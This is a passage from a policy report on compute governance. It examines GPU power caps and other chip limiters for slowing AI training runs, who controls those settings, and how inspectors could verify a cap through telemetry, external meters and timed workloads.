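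H100s already have counters that track FLOP, but these are debugging tools that weren't designed to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough data centers to have the new chips. Even in the shortest case, 5.5 years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more than 400-fold if software kept improving threefold a year. A power cap could substitute for secure metering for only the first year or so of that wait.

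Under offline licensing, a chip needs a signed permit that expires after a set time or amount of compute. In one design from RAND, a US research institute, a GPU without a valid licence falls back to 1% of its performance. At that speed, the example run would take eight years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* predicts that a firmware update could add licensing to existing chips within a year, but rates that version's resistance to tampering as low. Ansari puts the stronger version, enforced by the hardware itself, in the "requires R&D" category.

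An off-switch inside the chip works like a licence with no fallback speed, so the chip stops when its authorisation runs out. Ansari rates this as requiring research too. Limits on cluster size are closer to being usable. A regulator could require low-bandwidth cables between groups of chips, or physical separation. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites work at Google DeepMind that achieved similar results when training models across sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, so these limits are becoming less effective.

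### The Princeton throttles

The best evidence on whether a limiter can single out AI work comes from on-chip throttles that Ma and Forzani simulated at Princeton. They cut one resource at a time to an eighth of its normal level and measured how much this slowed the matrix multiplications typical of prefill and of decode. In the table, the L2 cache is the on-chip memory that all of a GPU's cores share, and "shared memory" is a small, fast store inside each core.

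| Resource cut to an eighth | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache delay (eight times longer) | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache response rate | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% |
| Clock of the on-chip interconnect | 87% | 59% |
| Clock of the L2 cache | 70% | 30% |
| Clock of the main memory | 60% | 68% |

The first four rows are the throttles that the team chose to develop. Each slows one phase much more than the other, so a limiter meant to slow both would have to combine at least two. The delay throttle works on small batches and the others on large ones. The crossover is between about 512 and 1,024 tokens processed together.

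The clock cuts, which the team set aside as too coarse, don't quite match a power cap, because a cap on an NVIDIA GPU doesn't change the memory clock. In the simulation, slowing the main memory cut decode speed by 68%, so limiting the memory clock would slow decode, which a power cap barely affects.

The team also ran six other GPU programs, including scientific simulations, graphics and format conversion. The three cache throttles slowed these far less than they slowed the language-model work. The shared-memory throttle also had a much smaller effect on them, except on a wave simulation that relies on shared memory. Switching off some of the GPU's cores slowed nearly every program. A power cap probably behaves more like switching off cores, because it also reduces arithmetic speed for any program that draws enough power.

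The Princeton result comes from a simulator, so it is weaker evidence than the Erlangen measurements on real chips, and it covers only inference. Nobody has tested whether training, which is compute-bound like prefill, would slow by the same 80%. If it did, the example run would take about 146 days, compared with 91 under a 200 W cap.

The table compares the limiters on the example run.

| Limiter | Strongest effect on the run | Work it affects | Readiness |
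|---|---|---|---|
| Power cap | 29 days become 91 | Anything that draws a lot of power | Works on installed GPUs |
| Suspending a cloud account | Stops it | One customer's | In use, for rented chips only |
| FLOP quota in the chip | Stops it at the quota | All arithmetic on the chip | Years of development |
| Licence in firmware | Slows it to about 1% | Everything on the chip | Perhaps a year, but easy to tamper with |
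| Off-switch in the chip | Stops it | Everything on the chip | Years of development |
| Limit on cluster size | Uncertain, and weakening | Jobs that need many linked chips | Under a year with cables or separation |
| On-chip memory throttles | Perhaps 146 days | Mostly language models | Simulation only |

Power caps have the weakest effect of the limiters covered here whose strength is known, and they are among the least selective. But they work today on chips that operators own.

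### What compute thresholds rely on instead

None of the 20 mechanisms Ansari compiled from the compute-governance literature of 2022 to 2026 is a power cap, so probably no prominent proposal from those years relied on one. The closest mechanism is remotely slowing down chips whose licence has lapsed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* has its own list of mechanisms, from FLOP caps to export controls, which also omits power caps.

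Ansari's list includes power only as something for inspectors to measure. They could estimate how many FLOP a site has performed from its energy consumption, which reverses this section's procedure. Power caps would make that estimate too low, because an H100 capped at 400 W does about 44% more training per unit of GPU energy than one at 700 W. An inspector who assumed uncapped chips would miss about 30% of the compute.

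Existing thresholds rely mostly on what developers report. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. The US order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the UK tests models by voluntary agreement. Ansari finds that none of the three has an independent technical way to check the compute figures.

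Treaty proposals add physical control. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two ways to verify through compute, controlling where AI hardware goes and changing how it is designed. O'Gara and colleagues focus on the second, with chips that could produce trustworthy reports of how much compute a training run used. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify compliance with rules on AI data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require verification hardware in the data centers and a separate data center that all sides have checked and trust.

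*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes furthest. Its parties would report every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, and update the register at least every 90 days. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of total compute, and on-site inspectors from both the US and China would have to approve the run in writing. Because the inspectors could refuse permission, they would have little use for a power cap.

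### Rules that a crude limiter could serve

A cap could still be useful before such a system exists, or where nobody has the authority to stop a run outright.

A power cap could delay a training run. The draft agreement gives its parties 120 days to find their AI chips and move them into declared facilities. In that time the example cluster could perform 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP without a cap and 1.3 × 10²⁶ at 200 W. An operator trying to finish a model before inspectors arrived would lose two-thirds of its compute, but could still complete the 10²⁶ run. The delay is more useful if the cap is imposed partway through a run. With half of the example run left, a 200 W cap would extend the remaining 15 days to 46, which might be long enough to test the partly trained model or negotiate over whether training should continue.

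A mild cap might also build confidence between rival states. Under the draft agreement, they would start with joint declarations and exchanges of information, and only later test ways of verifying how the other side uses its chips. The draft doesn't mention power caps, but the states could agree on one at an early stage and practise confirming it on each other's declared clusters. This would slow training only slightly. The computing center where Ma and colleagues tested their language models already sets its H200 nodes to 600 W instead of 700 W, and at that limit an H200 keeps 93% of its pre-training speed. The experience of setting and checking a limit together would matter more than the compute removed. If the two sides couldn't agree on whether a 600 W cap was in force, they would learn that they weren't ready for a stricter rule before giving up much compute.

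Finally, a power cap could be a stage before shutdown. A regulator could respond to a violation with a 400 W cap, then 200 W, and then an order to switch the cluster off. This would keep some services running in the meantime, since a fully loaded H100 server still generates text at 36% of its normal speed under the 200 W cap.

Switching off 68% of the chips would reduce training by about as much as capping all of them at 200 W, and the remaining chips could answer users at full speed. So the regulator should prefer a deep cap to a partial shutdown only when the operator needs every chip, for instance because a model fills the whole cluster's memory, or when the limit must be imposed and lifted quickly. In either case the regulator needs a way to carry out the final step, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s held at 200 W still performs 10²⁴ FLOP every 22 hours.

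## Who can set, raise or remove the limit

If a regulator orders a 200 W cap, whether it stays in place on installed machines depends on who writes the firmware, who holds the passwords and who can physically reach the servers. The operator usually has both the passwords and physical access.

### A 700 W limit that nobody remembered setting

In June 2025 a user of NVIDIA's developer forum ran into a forgotten power cap, described in the thread *Cannot set GraceHopper PowerCap over 700W*. The user had QCT and Supermicro servers with the same GH200 Grace Hopper, which joins an NVIDIA CPU to a GPU of the H100's generation. The Supermicro servers were slower, and nvidia-smi showed that their power limit was 700 W instead of 900 W, the GPU's default and maximum.

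The user could lower the limit to 600 W from the operating system. When the user then requested 900 W, nvidia-smi printed a message that the limit had gone from 600 to 900 W, but the GPU's effective limit rose only to 700 W. The BMC had its own 700 W limit, and the lowest limit applies. Using the BMC's administrator account, the user raised that limit to 900 W with one request and could then raise the nvidia-smi limit too. The user never learned who had set the 700 W limit.

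The out-of-band cap therefore held against someone with root on the host, as an outsider would want, but not against the owner. Changing it required no approval from NVIDIA or Supermicro, only a password that owners normally have.

The cap was also hard to notice. The detailed power report from nvidia-smi listed 700 W as both the "current" and the "requested" limit and didn't mention the BMC, so the user found the problem only by comparing two kinds of server. Most administrators who found an unexplained limit would probably treat it as a fault and remove it, so a regulator who sets a cap should have the operator record who set it, when and under what order.

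### What each party can do today

NVIDIA controls the range of possible limits. The VBIOS, part of the GPU's firmware, fixes the maximum, and the GPU runs only firmware that carries NVIDIA's digital signature. The GPU can check the signature with a public key, but producing a valid one requires NVIDIA's secret key, so the GPU would reject a file in which an owner or regulator had edited the maximum. NVIDIA could sign a version with a 400 W maximum, but owners would have to install it, and few would do so voluntarily.

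The server maker writes the BMC's firmware, which determines the limits that an administrator can choose out-of-band. The Lenovo model that offers nothing below 500 W is an example. The maker could add lower settings or remove the option to raise a limit, but again only through an update that the owner installs. It also chooses the settings that the machine ships with. The 700 W limit in the Grace Hopper case may have been set by the maker, a reseller or an earlier administrator.

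The owner has root on the host and the administrator account on the BMC, so they can lift any limit that someone else sets through either channel. Taking away the owner's BMC password would help only temporarily, because someone with physical access to a server can eventually regain control of it. Today's caps protect against mistakes and against people who have neither root nor BMC administrator access, but not against a determined owner.

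Rented machines are the one common case in which the party that wants more compute lacks the credentials to raise the limit. What a cloud customer can change depends on what the provider rents out. Someone who sends prompts to a hosted model can't change any limit. A tenant who rents a whole server with root access can change the in-band limit, but the provider normally keeps the BMC account. If the provider sets the cap through the BMC and blocks the server's internal network connection between the operating system and the BMC, the tenant can't lift the cap.

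A regulator could make cloud providers responsible for enforcing the cap. Providers already record chip-hours and power draw for billing, according to Ansari, so they have much of the data needed to show that a tenant's servers are running under a cap. But a provider has little reason to slow its largest customers unless the law requires it, and a tenant can spread its work over several providers.

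The power company can meter a site, limit the capacity it supplies, refuse a connection and, where the law allows, cut the power. It has no account on the servers, so it can't set a GPU's limit.

### Taking the setting out of the owner's hands

An outsider could make a cap harder to lift in roughly four ways, which differ in whose help they need and who could misuse them.

| Lock | Who has to cooperate | Who could misuse it | When it could work |
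|---|---|---|---|
| Outside key for changes | GPU maker, owner, key holder | Anyone who obtains the key | After new firmware; a stronger version needs new chips |
| Maximum fixed in firmware | GPU maker, owner | The GPU maker | After new firmware |
| Sealed power feed | Owner, inspectors | Someone with access to the building | Now |
| Legal duty with penalties | Legislature, courts, inspectors | The government that enforces it | After a law passes |

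The GPU's firmware could refuse to raise a limit unless an outside party, such as a regulator, had digitally signed the request. Each request might contain the GPU's serial number, the new limit and an expiry date. The regulator could post the signed requests on a memory stick, so the GPUs wouldn't need to accept commands over the internet.

When a GPU's authorisation runs out, it could return to full power or drop to its minimum, and both options have drawbacks. If it returns to full power, an operator can escape the cap by ignoring the regulator. If it drops to its minimum, the operator has to keep cooperating, but a lost key or a lapsed budget at the regulator would cut an H100 cluster to about a third of its training speed. A regulator would probably want GPUs to drop to minimum power, but with long authorisation periods, so that an administrative failure would take months to slow them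 down.

A stolen key is the obvious danger. If one key controlled every chip, a thief could cut 100,000 H100s from 700 to 200 W at once, slowing their owner's work by about two-thirds and suddenly removing 50 MW of demand from the grid. Separate keys for each site would limit the damage, as would requiring two organisations to sign every change. Losing the key to a power cap is still less dangerous than losing the key to an off-switch, because a thief who could only move the power limit within the H100's accepted range could slow the chips but not stop them.

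A lock in firmware would be weak against a government with a good laboratory. Some of the designs for metering compute that Ansari reviews put the check in the chip itself, and the same circuits could presumably guard a power limit. One design spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks licences against a public key written permanently at the factory, and can disable some essential circuitry. At under 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but all are exposed on the chip's surface. Another design puts a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors all the instructions and data that reach the AI chip. This is easier to protect physically, but one successful break defeats it, and nobody has published how much the monitoring would slow computation.

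Ansari argues that governance hardware needs to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, meaning that inspectors can see when someone has interfered with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies this standard to nuclear material. For a power cap, this is much easier than making the limit impossible to lift. Inspectors would need a way to see that an owner had lifted it, and there would have to be some consequence for doing so.

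Neither root users nor the BMC could raise the limit above a 400 W maximum fixed in a signed VBIOS. No one would need to hold a key after installation, and no outsider could use the VBIOS to slow the chips further. But changing the limit, even to correct a mistake, would require installing new firmware on every board. The regulator would also have to ensure that owners can't go back to the old version, which NVIDIA has already signed. NVIDIA would have to make the chips reject that version, and inspectors would have to check which version each GPU is running.

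**A sealed power feed.** Inspectors could put numbered seals on the smaller breakers or reduced set of power shelves discussed earlier. This needs no help from NVIDIA and creates nothing that a hacker could reach. It also gives the operator a reason to cap its own chips, so the regulator would not need to guard the setting. The cluster of 100,000 H100s from the last section needs about 91 MW if the rest of each server draws 209 W per GPU. With a 61 MW feed, the operator could run 67,000 chips at full power and get 67% of the original training throughput, or cap all 100,000 at 400 W and keep 82%.

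The danger is still an overload, which would stop every job in the building, including those of hospitals or banks that rent servers there. The seal also covers only the feeds the inspectors know about.

A law could leave the credentials for changing the limit with the owner and punish anyone who raises it. Most safety rules work this way, and the approach needs no new technology. A purely commercial operator obeys only if p · F is larger than G, where p is the chance that inspectors catch a violation, F is the fine, and G is the gain from cheating.

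Buying enough extra H100s to make up for a 200 W cap on 100,000 of them would cost about $6.6 billion, so secretly lifting the cap could be worth up to that much to an operator who would otherwise have bought the chips. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the fine would have to be more than $13 billion to deter this. For a 400 W cap, the extra chips would cost about $680 million and the fine would have to be about $1.4 billion. Few regulators can impose fines that large, so personal criminal liability for executives might deter more. Protecting staff who report violations might also deter more, because it is hard to raise the limits on thousands of servers without several people knowing.

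These locks would work better together. The legal duty is necessary in any case, because the owner has to admit inspectors and install firmware. The sealed feed plus the legal duty seems the most practical first attempt, since it needs neither a new product from NVIDIA nor a key that someone could steal.

### Who can already order a data center to use less

Texas gives outsiders more authority over a data center's electricity than most places do. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers sites that demand 75 MW or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 need equipment that lets the utility curtail them when the grid operator, ERCOT, has to disconnect customers to keep the system running. In a less severe emergency, ERCOT can have such sites reduce their load or switch to backup generators.

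Switching to generators relieves the grid as much as slowing the chips does, but it doesn't limit compute. The law covers the power a site takes from the public network, so a data center that runs on diesel through an emergency has complied.

The 75 MW threshold is also high for an AI rule. By the server figures above, 75 MW would supply about 82,000 H100s, not counting cooling, and that many would finish the 10²⁶ FLOP run from the last section in about 35 days.

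State authorities added to these powers during 2026, and gave some ground as well:

- In July the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved "ride-through" rules, covered by DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*. These concern how data centers behave when voltage or frequency on the grid strays from normal.
- Later that month it approved an AI data center next to a wind farm. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, reports that the order requires rapid curtailment in grid emergencies and limits the site's part in demand-response programmes, which normally pay customers for using less. The order may become a template for other sites that take power directly from a generator.
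- The commission and ERCOT then asked for more authority over data centers, according to Weber (2026), in *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*. Abbott had told them to regulate the sites' use of the grid more closely.
- In August Abbott ordered an audit of every data-center request in the connection queue. Projects that don't disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effect on the community could be denied access to the grid, as Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, explains.
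- In September the commission adopted connection rules that were softer than its March proposal. It dropped a non-refundable fee and gave projects more time to reach their milestones, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*.

The state has the most leverage before a site connects to the grid, when it can withhold a connection the developer badly wants. After that, its power to reduce the site's load applies mostly during grid emergencies and ends when they do. These rules give Texas officials no authority to slow a training run because of what the model might be able to do. They do show that a legislature can make remote curtailment a condition of connecting a large data center, and that developers still want to build there.

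The ride-through rules point to a problem with using the power supply to restrict AI. Grid operators worry about large sites disconnecting suddenly, because supply then exceeds demand and the grid's frequency rises. An order to cut a gigawatt of AI load would therefore have to allow a gradual reduction, agreed with the grid operator beforehand, even if the regulator wanted an immediate cut.

### How much leverage electricity gives

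The argument for limiting compute through the energy system starts with the fact that large sites are hard to hide. Chips can be smuggled in a suitcase and trained models can be copied, but a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, transformers and a grid connection that takes years to obtain. The utility already meters the site's power use, and energy regulators already have inspectors, emergency powers and, in Texas, the equipment to curtail it. A limit on the power supply doesn't depend on NVIDIA's cooperation or the owner's passwords, so it might hold where a limit on the chip had failed.

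There is also precedent for treating some kinds of computing differently. Hydro-Québec, the public utility in Quebec, has a separate tariff for cryptocurrency mining that applies from 50 kW of installed capacity. If a customer declares another use and the utility finds them mining within five years of connecting, they face different connection costs. A utility could similarly ask whether a new site will train large models, but it would need someone else to check the answer because an electricity company has no expertise in AI.

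On-site generation is the main weakness. In the sealed-feed example, the operator was 30 MW short of running every chip at full power, which a single industrial gas turbine could supply. A rule on site power would have to count every generator and battery behind the meter, and the regulator would need authority over fuel deliveries or the right to inspect. Some energy policy is making this harder. Ireland's regulator requires new data centers to provide generation on or near the site that can run on demand. This protects the Irish grid but also makes the sites easier to run without it.

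A few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, but almost every country can generate electricity, so an operator facing a strict power limit can build elsewhere. A deep cut to a site's supply would also disrupt any ordinary cloud services that share the building with AI. Controls on electricity look most useful as a backstop for the largest sites, in countries that already host them, and as a source of information about where those sites are. They can do little to limit a moderately sized cluster whose owner has a turbine.

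### The dispute over remote control

Chipmakers object much more strongly to outside control of the chip than to outside control of the power supply. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, rejects any built-in control that could disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent. NVIDIA calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

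The main precedent for a government-held key to a power limit is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993, with keys held in escrow so that the government could read encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and NVIDIA adds that the existence of government access was enough to undermine users' trust. Unlike a Clipper key, a key to a power limit would not expose any data, but someone would still have to keep it safe for years, and customers would still have to trust the government that held it.

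NVIDIA has a commercial interest in opposing such controls, because foreign buyers may avoid chips that Washington could slow down, but that doesn't make its security argument wrong. The argument is strongest against a secret switch that works over a network and stops the chip completely, and weaker against a publicly documented limit that can't go below 200 W and that a regulator can change only with a signed file delivered by hand. NVIDIA's statement doesn't discuss that kind of limit, though its objection to anything "beyond user control" seems to cover it.

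NVIDIA accepts software that the customer chooses to run. Grid operators can already use its DPS software to slow its GPUs remotely at sites whose owners have agreed to it. The disagreement is about consent and who controls the limit.

Lawmakers in Washington have also mostly stayed away from throttling. The main bill about controls on installed chips is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Chairman Brian Mast said that exporters need confidence that the chips don't end up with the Chinese military.

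Huizenga also offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that leave the country. This could be an inspection, a statement by a trusted US company that all its chips are accounted for, or a location check by ping. In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km from the server.

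The amendment includes a clause stating that it does not direct the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also does not direct the department to require physical changes to the hardware for location checks, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. A mandatory 400 W limit would hinder a chip's capability, so the clause covers it. The clause doesn't forbid such a limit under some other law, but a regulator would need a new statute to cap an American cluster.

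Even the bill's tracking mandates have met resistance. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that NVIDIA staff told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays this from MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine, so the claim rests on a cosponsor's word.

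NVIDIA's behaviour suggests that Foster is right about feasibility. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers to monitor their chips across data centers. On 30 November 2026 it said that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, adds that the software can track processors for US government audits. NVIDIA presents the tool as a way to monitor chips, and there is no sign that the company means to use it to slow them.

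Congress looks likely to pass the tracking requirement. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws* (2026) reported in November that allegations about NVIDIA's chief executive had improved the chances of three chip measures in the defence bill, including this one. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval they needed to join the bill. The other two measures would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

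Successive drafts of the Chip Security Act have become weaker. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author has no legal training, compares the May 2025 text with the committee's March 2026 version. The March version extends the deadline for requiring security mechanisms from 180 days to a year, and enhanced mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the law passes. Rehman also points out that "periodic" inspections give a smuggler time to move chips unless some inspections are unannounced. Inspections of a power cap would have the same weakness. The June amendment weakens the bill further by changing a rule that "includes" a duty to report failed checks and tampering to one that "may include" it.

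Two provisions could still help someone who later wanted to cap chips abroad. The first would let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it would be valuable for verifying a treaty, and no one can cap or inspect a cluster without knowing that it exists. The second would require the department to study how well different methods prevent owners from tampering with their chips, and to estimate what it would cost to defeat each method at scale. Those estimates would cover only exported chips, but they could also be useful for domestic caps, because the owner of a capped cluster in Texas has the same kind of access to the hardware.

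## Checking that a cap is in force

An owner with the right passwords can lift a power cap at any time, so anyone who relies on a cap has to check that it still works. There are four checks, listed here in order of effort:

1. Read the enforced limit on each GPU.
2. Compare the GPU's reported power draw and core clock with that limit.
3. Measure the power of the server or rack with a separate meter.
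4. Run a known workload and time it.

Operators who cap their own machines can usually stop after the second check, because they have no reason to falsify the readings. An outsider needs to do all four checks and should do them unannounced.

### Reading the limit and the power draw

This command prints the enforced limit, two measures of power draw and the core clock for every NVIDIA GPU in a server, once a second:

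`nvidia-smi --query-gpu=enforced.power.limit,power.draw.average,power.draw.instant,clocks.sm --format=csv -l 1`

The limit shows only the setting at that moment. An operator could raise it a minute later, so an outsider needs a continuous log. The limit also doesn't show whether the cap has any effect. The Blackwell cards in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, for example, drew about 420 W each whether the limit was 600 or 500 W. Reading the draw and the clock together helps to separate the possible cases:

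| Power draw over several seconds | Core clock | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit | Below its maximum | The cap is slowing the job |
| Below the limit | Near its maximum | The job doesn't need that much power, so the cap is untested |
| Below the limit | Well below its maximum | Something else is slowing the chip, such as heat or a clock lock |
| Above the limit | At its minimum | The chip cannot slow down any further |
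| Above the limit | Well above its minimum | The cap isn't working |

These readings come from the GPU's own power sensor. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the sensors of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and compared the readings with an external meter for the cards in their laboratory. NVIDIA's documentation listed an accuracy of within 5 W, but the error was roughly 5% of the reading, or 35 W at 700 W. Each card's error was consistent, so an inspector can safely compare one card's readings at different caps. Comparing readings from two cards is riskier, because the error varied even between cards of the same model.

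The error in a GPU's power reading comes mainly from a small resistor on the board. The GPU passes its supply current through the resistor and calculates the current from the voltage across it. If the resistance is 5% lower than the value used in this calculation, the reading is 5% too low. The GPU uses the same sensor to enforce its power limit, so under a 400 W cap this card would draw about 421 W and report 400 W.

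An inspector should also average the readings over at least several seconds, and over longer on an A100. On an H100, the default reading is an average over the past second. The "instant" reading covers only 25 milliseconds out of every 100, as does every reading on an A100. When Yang and colleagues repeated one short program on an A100, the nvidia-smi readings ranged from 80 to 200 W. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an external measuring tool, reports that NVIDIA's sensors update only about ten times a second.

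Power can briefly exceed the limit while the cap is still in force. According to *Minos* (2026), a 700 W accelerator may draw up to twice that power for as long as 20 microseconds. *PACER* (2026) measured the power of AMD's MI300X every millisecond and found peaks above its 750 W TDP. The chip's firmware sets the clock speed according to the program's recent activity, so a sudden change in the work can raise the power before the firmware reacts. A rule should therefore define the limit as an average over a stated time, such as ten seconds.

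### Caps that GPUs exceeded

Some GPUs can stay above their power limit. Ujeniya and colleagues ran each benchmark 50 times at each power limit on 16 H100s and 16 H200s. Under a 200 W limit, the H200 drew about 250 W on the benchmark that mostly moves data to and from memory, while both chips kept to 200 W when multiplying matrices.

An H200 capped at 200 W drew more than that even with its core clock at the minimum of 345 MHz. Ujeniya and colleagues attribute this to the H200's memory, which a cap doesn't slow and which can draw more than 200 W on its own. The H100's memory draws much less, and the H100 stayed within 200 W without reaching its minimum clock.

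This overshoot matters more for planning electrical circuits than for limiting compute. A thousand H200s could draw 250 kW on a circuit planned for 200 kW. But at 345 MHz the cores run at 17% of their top speed, so each chip can do at most 17% of its peak arithmetic. The overshoot was also easy to see, since the team recorded it with nvidia-smi.

The MI300X's failure to keep to limits below 400 W is more serious for someone trying to limit compute. The speeds in *AI Application Benchmarking* suggest how far the caps fell short. Raising the limit from 200 to 300 W made an H100 train the image model ResNet-50 56% faster, but made the MI300X only 2% faster. In language-model pre-training, the MI300X set to 200 W kept 70% of its 400 W speed, while the H100 kept 39%. A regulator who read only the settings would greatly overestimate how much the caps had slowed the MI300X.

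### Using a separate meter

An operator who wants to cheat can also make the GPU's readings wrong. Someone with root access could replace the monitoring software with a version that prints false numbers. Yang and colleagues describe an older hardware trick, in which overclockers, who run chips beyond their rated speed, bridge the measuring resistor so that the GPU underestimates its power draw. If the bridge halved the resistance, a GPU with a 400 W cap could draw up to 800 W while reporting 400 W. To speed up a large training job, an operator would have to alter every GPU, because the job runs at the speed of its slowest chip.

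A meter on the server's power cable can expose both tricks. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, compared GPU readings with an external meter for two NVIDIA GPU models. The meter reading rose almost exactly in a straight line with the GPU reading, with a constant offset for the rest of the machine. An inspector could run a server's GPUs at several loads and plot the meter reading against the total that the GPUs report. The slope should be slightly above 1, because the power supplies lose some energy as heat. If the GPUs report half their real draw, the slope will be about 2.

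The cap should also be visible at the meter. Eight H100s capped at 400 W would draw 3,200 W. The rest of the server drew 1,669 W in NVIDIA's sample telemetry, which would bring the total to about 4,900 W before losses in the power supplies. Without the cap, the total could reach about 7,300 W.

A reading below 4,900 W doesn't prove that every GPU is capped. If four of the GPUs ran at 700 W and the other four sat idle at about 65 W each, all eight together would draw 3,060 W, less than the 3,200 W that the cap allows. A server meter also misses any power that reaches the machine through a second cable. An inspector also has to look inside the server and at the individual GPU readings.

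Many servers have power sensors outside the GPU. *Where Does the Energy Go?* reports the power of the processors, memory, fans and whole server, read once a second from the baseboard management controller (BMC). *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) compares on-chip, off-chip and node-level sensors on AMD machines in HPE's Cray line. The sensors outside the GPU help to find a faulty GPU sensor, but they also belong to the operator, so an outsider would still want their own meter.

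### Timing a known workload

A GPU that finishes a test too quickly has more power than its cap allows, whatever its telemetry shows. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a program that draws more power than the cap allows, and fix its input data.
2. Run it on each GPU without a cap, for long enough that the chip warms up, and record the throughput.
3. Set the cap and repeat the run.
4. On later visits, run the program again and compare the result with the capped speed.

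The choice of program matters because a light one runs at the same speed with or without the cap. *GROMACS Unplugged* (2025) found that on an A100, which has a TDP of up to 400 W, caps slowed small molecular simulations only below about 150 W and larger ones only below about 250 W. Matrix multiplication is a better test, because in the Erlangen measurements it drew all the power each cap allowed on both the H100 and the H200. The data has to stay the same between runs because its content also affects power draw.

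GPUs of the same model also run at different speeds. *PRISM* (2025) timed the same matrix multiplication across production clusters of V100s, A100s, H100s and H200s, and found differences of 1.6% to 14% between GPUs. *GEM* (2026) found lasting differences between units of the same chip for Amazon's Trainium, the MI300X and NVIDIA's L40, and the same units were the fastest and slowest at every batch size. Manufacturing variation is one cause. One of the H200s in Erlangen consistently drew about 10% more memory power than the others, which leaves less power for its cores under a cap.

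An inspector should therefore compare each GPU with its own earlier result rather than with a published figure. An H200 pre-trains Llama 3 about 10% more slowly at 500 W than at 600 W, so a naturally fast chip at 500 W could look like an average one at 600 W. Using the chip's own baseline removes that problem, but a single GPU's speed also varies over time, by 1% to 6.5% according to *PRISM*. A 600 W cap, which slows the H200 by only 7%, would be hard to confirm from one run. If an operator secretly raised a 200 W cap to 400 W, the speed would more than double and the test would easily detect the change.

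A normal result shows only that the GPU was capped during the test. An operator who expects an inspection can restore the cap beforehand and lift it afterwards. If the servers are for rent, a regulator could avoid this by renting one under an ordinary customer's name and timing the workload there. For a private cluster, the regulator would need the right to run tests at short notice.

### Sensors that the operator doesn't control

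Between visits, inspectors would get most of their information through the operator's equipment, and the telemetry from nvidia-smi, the BMC and the power shelves could all be false. Proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore consider sensors physically separate from the chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, gives the fullest account. It describes six layers of verification, one of which is analogue sensors that measure quantities such as power. Inspectors could add these sensors to existing data centers, whereas secure monitoring built into the chips might require replacing millions of GPUs.

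The best place for the meters depends on how much error the inspectors can accept. A few ordinary electricity meters could cover a whole site, but they would measure cooling, networks and processors together. A meter on the power distribution unit that feeds each server would be more precise. Measuring a single chip precisely might require adding a part between the chip and its power supply, which would mean altering the server. Covering every data-center GPU would take millions of sensors.

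Inspectors would also have to protect the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and checking that the measured power matches the site's cooling equipment and heat output. The operator would also worry that a sensor could contain a spying device. To address this, both sides could agree on an open design, the operator could take apart a random sample of the meters, and inspectors could read the logs on site under supervision, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities.

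*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses power monitoring mainly to find data centers. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips draws as much electricity as a small city and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Finding these sites helps establish which machines a cap should cover, but not whether the cap is in force.

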